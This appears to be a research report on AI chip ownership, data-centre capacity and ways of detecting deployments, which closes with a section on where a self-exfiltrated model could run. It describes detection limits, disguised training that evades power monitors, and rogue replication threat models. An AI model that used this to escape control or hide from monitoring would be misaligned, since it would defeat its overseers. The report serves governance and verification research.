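Nearly all published figures on this subject come from one research group, Epoch AI, which combines company accounts, analysts' estimates, customs records, building permits and satellite images. Its estimates mostly agree, but some are based on others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

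Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners* page, it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents do not measure memory. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has more memory. SGLang's basic setup for Kimi K3 therefore needs only 16 H200s, compared with 32 H100s. An owner with 16 H100-equivalents may be able to host the model if the chips are H200s, but may fall far short if they are H100s. The unit is also a poor guide to growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while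 its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google had around 5 million of them, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million. The hyperscalers' combined share is rising, and Epoch AI puts it at 63% in early 2024.

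Companies based in China owned just over 5%. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and SpaceX now owns, had a little under 3% in its two main data centers. CoreWeave and many smaller owners held the rest, about a fifth of the total, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this last group, which matters most for counting possible hosts.

These figures cover chips from five makers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) and count each chip when it is sold, which can be months before it is switched on. The figures also go out of date quickly. If capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, more than 60% of current capacity was added during that year.

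### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table adds the chips' owners to the December 2025 estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time.

| Developer | Capacity used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips | Share of world |
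|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI | 4% |

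These were probably the five developers with the most computing capacity, and together they used about 38% of the world's total. The total of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold. If the delay were two quarters, the total would be 12 million and the five would have used 51%, so they probably, but not certainly, used less than half.

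Much of the rest has little to do with chatbots. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose advertisements and posts. Google also rents about half of its machine-learning capacity to cloud customers or uses it to serve business customers. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models account for some of the rest.

The leading developers' share is probably larger now. OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in 2025, while the world's total capacity tripled. Anthropic has since rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

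The official user of a site may not be its final user. At the Sines campus in Portugal, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Microsoft gets capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents some of it to its own customers. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on hardware that the developers' totals leave out. Epoch AI estimates that including the hardware that serves OpenAI's models this way, which OpenAI does not operate, would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

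Several companies may therefore be able to contain the same model by stopping it. At Anthropic's largest site, Anthropic can shut down its own software, and Amazon, which owns the machines, can cut them off. But no developer controls all the hardware that holds its model.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's site database began in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which had about 15% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. In late November it had 99 sites, whose computers could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The table shows the five sites that can draw the most, with Epoch AI's latest figures.

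| Site | Owner | Main users | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

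New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's Trainium2, an older and less efficient chip. The five sites account for 28% of the power in the database. If they also account for 28% of the computing capacity in the database, they hold about 13% of the world's computing capacity.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. In June, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

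Epoch AI's *Methodology* page estimates that each gigawatt of computers costs $38 billion, including the buildings. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion.

The database covered an estimated 46% of world capacity on December 3, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have a lot of capacity. Often nobody outside the companies knows who uses a site or how much of it they use.

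Rankings also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI counts buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, as one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that groups more distant campuses and puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus cluster has more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, but only about half of that is for AI.

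### China

Chips that Chinese companies bought openly by the end of 2025 make up just over 5% of world capacity. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that the companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Adding the median estimate, 660,000, would raise China's share to a little over 8%. A separate analysis of customs records and domestic production counts chips by location, regardless of owner, and finds that about 10% of the capacity added since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States.

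Outsiders know more about Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, than about any other Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page tracks it building by building. Huawei owns the chips, which are its own Ascend 910B and 910C. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, when its first building opened, and 81,000 in August 2026, after two more buildings had begun operating. It should reach 141,000 in early 2028.

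Horinger has about 5.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2. It is much less efficient, with 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt versus about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

Each of Horinger's chips is slower than an H100, so the site must have more than 81,000 of them. At 32 chips per instance, as in SGLang's Ascend setups, that would be enough to run at least 2,500 instances of Kimi K3.

Memory could limit how many more such sites China builds with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

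The site database is particularly incomplete for China. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the database's 86 sites in September were Chinese, because little can be verified from open sources. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives much larger numbers for 2023, in official-sounding categories: 14 national supercomputing centers, 60 "intelligent computing" centers (the Chinese term for data centers built for AI) and 633 other large data centers. These counts don't show how many AI chips each center had, but the first two categories alone total 74 sites that might be able to host a large model.

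### Smaller companies, universities and governments

Telephone companies and regional cloud providers own enough chips to host many instances. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm publishes, lists owners of B200 and B300 chips that are not in the big 72-chip racks. These owners could host the following numbers of Kimi K3 instances at 16 chips per instance, the minimum for the B200. The numbers would double with B300s.

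| Owner | Chips | Instances of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, Germany | 10,000 | 625 |
| SoftBank, Japan | 4,000 | 250 |
| Naver Cloud, South Korea | 4,000 | 250 |
| E2E Networks, India | 1,024 | 64 |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | about 1,000 | about 62 |

These five owners account for nearly all of the 20,024 such chips in the index, so the index must be missing most of the smaller owners. It also tracks only about 100,000 chips in working GB200 and GB300 racks, while Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold 3.4 million by the end of 2025, more than 30 times as many. Most AI hardware never appears in a public announcement that names the owner and the number of chips.

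Universities and governments used to be among the largest owners. The private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public-sector capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. The public share is probably below 20%, because these figures come from a database of known clusters, and public institutions tend to publish details of their machines. A university with far less capacity than the hyperscalers can still have the four H100 servers that Kimi K3 needs.

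### How many places could host one instance

Nobody has published a count of the sites with enough connected memory to run a model like Kimi K3. Sales figures and lists of known clusters can narrow the range, though some steps in the estimate rely on guesses.

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which assumes that all of these chips are in 72-chip racks. Each rack has more than enough memory for Kimi K3. Epoch AI also estimates that about 2 million H200 chips were produced, enough to fill 125,000 pairs of eight-chip servers. This hardware could therefore host the model at no more than about 173,000 sites, even if every rack and every pair of servers were at a different site.

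The real number of sites is far lower, because owners put thousands of racks and servers together. The same hardware could hold about 425,000 instances of a model. About 300,000 would fit in the racks, with four 16-chip instances in each GB200 rack and nine 8-chip instances in each GB300 rack, and the H200s could hold another 125,000. These figures leave out H100s, AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and everything sold in 2026.

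Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* database lists more than 500 clusters, including many at universities and government laboratories. As of March 2025, it covered 10 to 20% of world capacity. If the missing clusters were the same average size as the listed ones, there would be 2,500 to 5,000 in all.

This method overcounts in some ways and undercounts in others. Some of the listed clusters are only planned, have shut down or use chips too old for Kimi K3. The hyperscalers' unlisted clusters are probably larger than average, so fewer of them would account for the missing capacity. But the database includes only clusters that were powerful for their time, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, so it leaves out companies and university departments with a few servers. Epoch AI no longer updates the database and recommends its site database instead, which is even more limited to large sites.

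**Small owners.** A third approach starts from the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that belong to CoreWeave and the smaller owners. The number of small installations depends on what share of this capacity they hold and how large they are:

places = 4 million × share in small installations / average size

| Share in small installations | Average size, in H100-equivalents | Places |
|---|---|---|
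| 5% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 50 | 16,000 |

The shares and sizes are guesses. Even the smallest average in the table is more than the 32 H100s in SGLang's setup, but some installations would be smaller than average, and some would have their chips spread over machines without fast links.

A reasonable central estimate is that several thousand sites could host a frontier model at the end of 2025, though the number could plausibly be as low as 1,000 or as high as 15,000. It has probably grown since then. The estimate excludes home-built clusters like the one with 16 DGX Sparks.

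Moonshot, Lambda and Umans all host Kimi K3 commercially, and any other company with the hardware can offer it too. The large cloud companies also sell access to open-weight models alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the number of commercial hosts is a poor estimate of the number of sites that could run Kimi K3, because two companies may rent servers in the same building, one company may use a dozen buildings, and a bank or laboratory that runs the model for its own staff has no reason to advertise it.

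Most of the sites in these estimates would have to stop or slow other work to run another instance of Kimi K3, because their hardware is already in use. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

The containment claim's second premise, that suitable hardware exists in only a few places, is therefore true of large deployments but false of small ones. Suppose a deployment needed 200,000 H100-equivalents at one site, or 1% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's June list, only 20 sites had that much or were due to have it by the end of November. Since the database covers about half of world capacity, the true number may be around 40. A deployment of a few dozen agents could use any of several thousand places. If the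 owners of the five largest sites shut them down, the world would lose about 13% of its AI capacity, but almost every place that could host one instance would still be running.

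## How visible a deployment is

Ten thousand eight-chip servers running Kimi K3 in one place would draw about 140 megawatts, and anyone who bought a satellite photo could see the site. A single server would not change how its building looks from outside. The containment claim's third premise, that people can watch the places where large models run, therefore depends on the size of the deployment and on who is watching. A stranger with a satellite photo, an electric utility, a chip seller and the owner of the servers each have different information.

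### What a satellite photo shows

To tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units look like boxes with fans on top. A warehouse of the same size usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

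A data center's external features are visible in satellite images with a resolution of 50 cm per pixel or better, though counting its cooling fans requires about 30 cm per pixel. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show fans, but they do show when builders clear the land and add a roof.

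Researchers rarely search whole countries this way. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a permit or a company announcement. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The photos can also reveal errors in what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis with their owners' announcements, and found that the visible progress did not always match what was announced. But the visible features vary between sites. Substations in China and the Emirates are often indoors, and Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious fans outside.

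### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the power that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates it in four steps:

1. Researchers identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
2. They estimate how much heat one unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products.
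3. They calculate the power of the computers as

   IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. The result is then multiplied by the ratio of the whole site's peak power to its computers' peak power. Unless there is better evidence, this ratio is assumed to be 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

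One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From a photo, the model gives the towers a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons per minute as 4.396 kilowatts of heat, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the estimate from the photo. With Google's ratio of 1.2, the building's computers could draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

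Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power of one chip and by 1.74, a factor that covers the rest of the server and the network. For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, 100 megawatts would mean about 57,000 chips. The photo doesn't show which chips are inside, so the researchers usually infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts the whole site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on an assumed mix of four types of TPU. It lists Google DeepMind as the likely user but marks this as speculative.

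Omaha is an unusually good match. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. In practice, the estimates have been between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those values. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so for an estimate of 190 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 136 and 266.

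Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausible for its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers therefore compare several sources where they can. For Stargate Abilene, six sources, including the substations, the gas turbines and the number of chips, gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

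### Heat, permits and electricity demand

A data center's cooling equipment shows how much power it could use, and a heat image may show whether it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite heat images to investors who want to know when a site starts operating, and Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones. Heat images can't show what the computers are doing, and satellites in general are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

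Permits are often more precise than photos. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center that has them normally needs an air quality permit, and many American local governments publish these online. The permit gives the number and capacity of the generators. Owners often choose that capacity to match the site's peak power, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power, so estimates based on permits can be too low. Plans also change after a permit is filed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the same Wisconsin site in January 2025. Outside the United States, permits may not be public.

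The local utility can tell from a site's electricity use that the customer is large, but not that it runs AI. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. It compares them with other sites that have steady loads of this size, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

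### Where the outside signs fade

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts. A site of that size typically has tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger ones.

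A 1-megawatt deployment usually uses an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. The computers in a 100-kilowatt deployment fit in a 12-meter container, with cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Millions of businesses use as much electricity as a deployment of that size.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the only four below, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

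Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computing with the same power. A B300 does roughly 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and 10 megawatts of B300 servers come to more than 12,000 H100-equivalents. As chips improve, a site can have more computing capacity before satellites are likely to find it.

The outside signs also reflect a whole site rather than any one deployment. One B300 server uses about 0.001% of the power used by the computers at Colossus 2, so a photo or an electricity bill would look the same with or without it.

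### Records of sales and rentals

Chips can also be traced through sales records, whatever the building that houses them looks like. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to specific companies. Another 1.1 million went to China, and the remaining 3.4 million went to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

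That is only 5% of the total, but it could run about 30,000 instances of Kimi K3 at 32 H100s each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are or who is using them. Quartz (2026) described doubts about whether Chinese companies had obtained NVIDIA's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses.

Governments could greatly improve these records because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC produces almost all of the processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the data center. This would work in principle for clusters of any size, but it would not find the chips already sold.

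When someone rents chips, the cloud company has a record of the account, the payment method, and which machines the customer used and for how long. These records cover deployments of any size, but a small one may not stand out. A single B300 server rents for about $17,500 a month, which would be an ordinary bill for a software company. The account holder may also be reselling the capacity, in which case the final user appears only in the reseller's records.

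Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Only two would require compute providers to check who their customers are, and only two would use financial intelligence.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States has begun to regulate who may use chips remotely. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for some AI chip export licenses. The buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

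A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) explained that its purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- **Who needs a license.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs one if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
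- **How much is significant.** The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s.
- **What counts as one data center.** Sites that share work over a network as a unified whole count together.
- **Later changes.** The rule also applies if the owner of chips already in place starts using them for such customers.
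- **Existing services.** A data center that already provided this much computing power to such companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise it may face export restrictions.

The same interim rule requires licenses to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

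Data center operators now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and how much capacity it uses. But the rule doesn't require them to find out what the customer runs. Its threshold is also high compared with the needs of one model, since 758 H100s could run 23 instances of Kimi K3. The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so its effect depends partly on how thoroughly companies check.

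### What instruments inside a data center show

People with access to the machines can learn much more about a deployment than outsiders can. Most research on this tries to distinguish training from inference, because proposed agreements would restrict training.

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. During inference, a model only runs forward from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then an update that changes the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. When many chips train a model together, they all compute and then exchange results in step, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

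Three studies measured how well instruments can pick up this difference:

| Study | What it measured | Data | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's supply cable | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected |

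For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip. They sorted the chip's work into training, inference and non-AI computing, and tested the method on models the classifier had not been trained on. All 17 models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a model the size of Kimi K3. An inspector would also need physical access to the chips.

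*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that detects training from readings NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. A cloud company can collect these readings from its customers' machines without slowing them down or seeing the data. A regulator can't rely on them as a cloud company can, because the chips' owner controls the software that reports them. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training, so one round of checks in a data center with 10,000 chips and no training would produce about 300 false alarms. When trained on one data-center chip and tested on another, it was usually over 90% accurate, but it often did poorly when trained only on consumer graphics cards.

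*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the method that needs the least access. It uses one power meter for a whole site, and the meter needs to take only two readings per second. The paper allows a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a continuously monitored site. All the data came from a simulation. Other equipment that switches on and off in a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

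All three teams also tested training that the operator had disguised. Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and caught at least 99% of runs with three of them. They caught 48 to 88% with the fourth, and at least 98% after adding a rule. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% in their tests.

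Simpler measurements support the same conclusion but are less reliable on their own. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training, at its peaks, left about 3% of the hardware's rated power unused, while inference left about 21%.

These methods are much less useful against a rogue deployment, because its agents would mostly be doing inference, and detecting inference on servers meant for it raises no alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests an approach that may work better. One of its detectors is trained only on the declared work and gives a high score to anything that differs from it, which might reveal a different model running on the same chips. But if unauthorized agents shared an instance with ordinary users, the chips would process everyone's tokens in the same batch, and a power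 reading could hardly separate them. The owner would have to look at the requests themselves.

### Network traffic

A training run spread over many servers sends large amounts of data between them at regular intervals. This traffic stays on the data center's internal network, where only the operator can see it. Koopmanschap and Barten say external traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and intermittent, and at best a weak sign of a training run.

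Inference sends even less data. In the InferenceX test described earlier, seven Kimi K3 sessions on one B300 server wrote at most 532 tokens per second. At about 3 bytes per token, that is 1.6 KB per second, less than an ordinary phone call. The agents' web searches and file transfers could add much more, depending on the task. Inference may not show up on the internal network either, since the server's eight chips exchange their results over NVLink.

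Moving the model is easier to notice. Kimi K3's weight file would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic could set an alarm for transfers of that size.

### Looking for undeclared data centers

No single method finds every site, so researchers studying how to enforce an AI agreement propose combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts to choose suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. It also notes that data centers buy many specialized parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts have useful records. Other proposals would protect whistleblowers, though a smaller site has fewer employees who could report it.

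Sensors can help confirm that a suspected site is a data center. Pumps, fans and compressors make noise and shake the ground, and nearby instruments can detect this even when the site is underground. The sensors have to be close to the building, so they are little use for finding unknown sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: controlling new chips, monitoring known sites and finding unknown ones. They expect finding unknown sites to be the first of the three to fail as the amount of computing power that matters shrinks. If governments tracked all new chips, they would mainly need one search, for the chips that already existed when an agreement began.

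### Thresholds for reporting a cluster

An agreement has to set a minimum cluster size below which its rules don't apply. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI chose to exclude most household and personal use. *Article II* of the treaty text, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, covers any set or network of AI chips above that threshold.

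The draft would also require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review set higher limits on computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters equivalent to about 100 H100s or more and prohibit those above about 10,000. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set these limits at about 1,000 and 100,000.

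MIRI's threshold is close to what Kimi K3 needs, but H100-equivalents don't measure memory. Eight B300s count as about 18 H100-equivalents, so the draft would cover them. Sixteen H200s, which can also run the model, count as exactly 16 and would fall just outside it. By NVIDIA's specifications, the home cluster of 16 DGX Sparks would count as only about 2. The omission matters less for MIRI's purpose, since slow chips are poorly suited to training a large model. A government that wanted to know where large models could run would need to count memory as well.

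### From one server to 10,000

The table applies these signs to four sizes of deployment, each using B300 servers at a single site with no other computers. The entries for heat images and permits are rough judgments, because nobody has published a minimum size for them.

| Sign | Who can see it | 1 server, 14 kW | 100 servers, 1.4 MW | 1,000 servers, 14 MW | 10,000 servers, 140 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
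| Cooling in satellite photos | Anyone | No | Looks like a hospital's | Usually | Yes |
| Heat images | Anyone who buys them | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| Permits | Anyone, where they are public | Wiring at most | Probably, for generators | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity demand | The utility | Unremarkable | Like a large hotel's | Stands out, but so do factories | Yes, with its own substation |
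| Monthly rent | The cloud company | $17,500 | $1.75 million | $17.5 million | $175 million |
| November 2026 rule, for Chinese customers | The exporter and the operator | Too small | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| MIRI's draft threshold | Inspectors | Just above it | Above it | Above it | Above it |
| Power and chip readings | The operator, or an inspector with access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

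Outsiders' chances of noticing a deployment rise most between 100 and 1,000 servers. A deployment of 100 servers could run thousands of Kimi K3 agents, but its building would look like many others from the street or in satellite images. At 1,000 servers, a photo would probably be enough to identify the building as a data center, and the electric utility would know it as one of its larger customers, but even then it might be missing from Epoch AI's database.

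If a deployment is a single server, the companies that sold it, rent it out or run it hold almost all the evidence of it. They can identify the machine and its customer from their own records, but they need a reason to look.

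## Where a model that left its developer could run

If a closed model copied its own weights to a server outside its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, the developer could no longer switch that copy off. What the copy did next would depend on the hardware available to it. Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for such a model, because the central size estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are between one and two times its size.

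### The argument from scarce hosting

Many people find the hardware requirement reassuring because they think an escaped model couldn't run well on home computers and would need data-center servers, which their owners could unplug. In the strongest version of this argument, a population of rogue copies also becomes easier to find as it grows, because each extra server costs more money and gives another owner a chance to notice.

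In an early online debate on this question, held when GPT-4 was the leading model, one participant estimated that a single instance needed about 128 H100s and guessed that a human-level system might need 1,000. They proposed tracking every cluster in the world that could host a dangerous model. Under this proposal, investigators who traced an attack to a set of racks could identify the model and have every known data center refuse to run it. A critic replied that tracking would get difficult at around 100 GPUs, and that almost any room could hide a server with ten. Kimi K3, a later model, runs on eight B300 GPUs, fewer than the critic's server would hold.

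Researchers who worry about escaped models accept parts of the argument. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) agrees that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. It says that finding one that an AI can also break into is probably the main obstacle to real-world self-replication.

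### A copy that nobody can recall

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team at the time, argued in 2023 that self-exfiltration would probably be impossible to reverse. A developer controls a model that runs on its own servers. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer has to ask their owner for help, and the owner may refuse or not answer. The model or a person helping it can also easily make backups, and investigators would have to find every one.

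Barnett sees a similar problem with models that have never escaped. Training a large model leaves copies of its weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A government that ordered a dangerous model deleted could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone, even if it was. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being trained. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch.

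Leike's argument and the argument from scarce hosting can both be right, because the first is about the weight file and the second is about running instances. Kimi K3's file fits on one large disk, where it can stay for years until hardware gets cheaper or someone offers a server. Scarce hardware can therefore delay running a stolen model, but the copy remains outside the developer's control.

Leike also expected the leading developers to soon overtake an escaped model, because it could not train a better successor without a very large number of GPUs. The model might do no more than pay its own cloud bills, perhaps through crime. Leike thought this could cause a lot of harm but would not necessarily be catastrophic.

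### METR's steps from one agent to many

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examines how a population of rogue AI agents might grow. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale.

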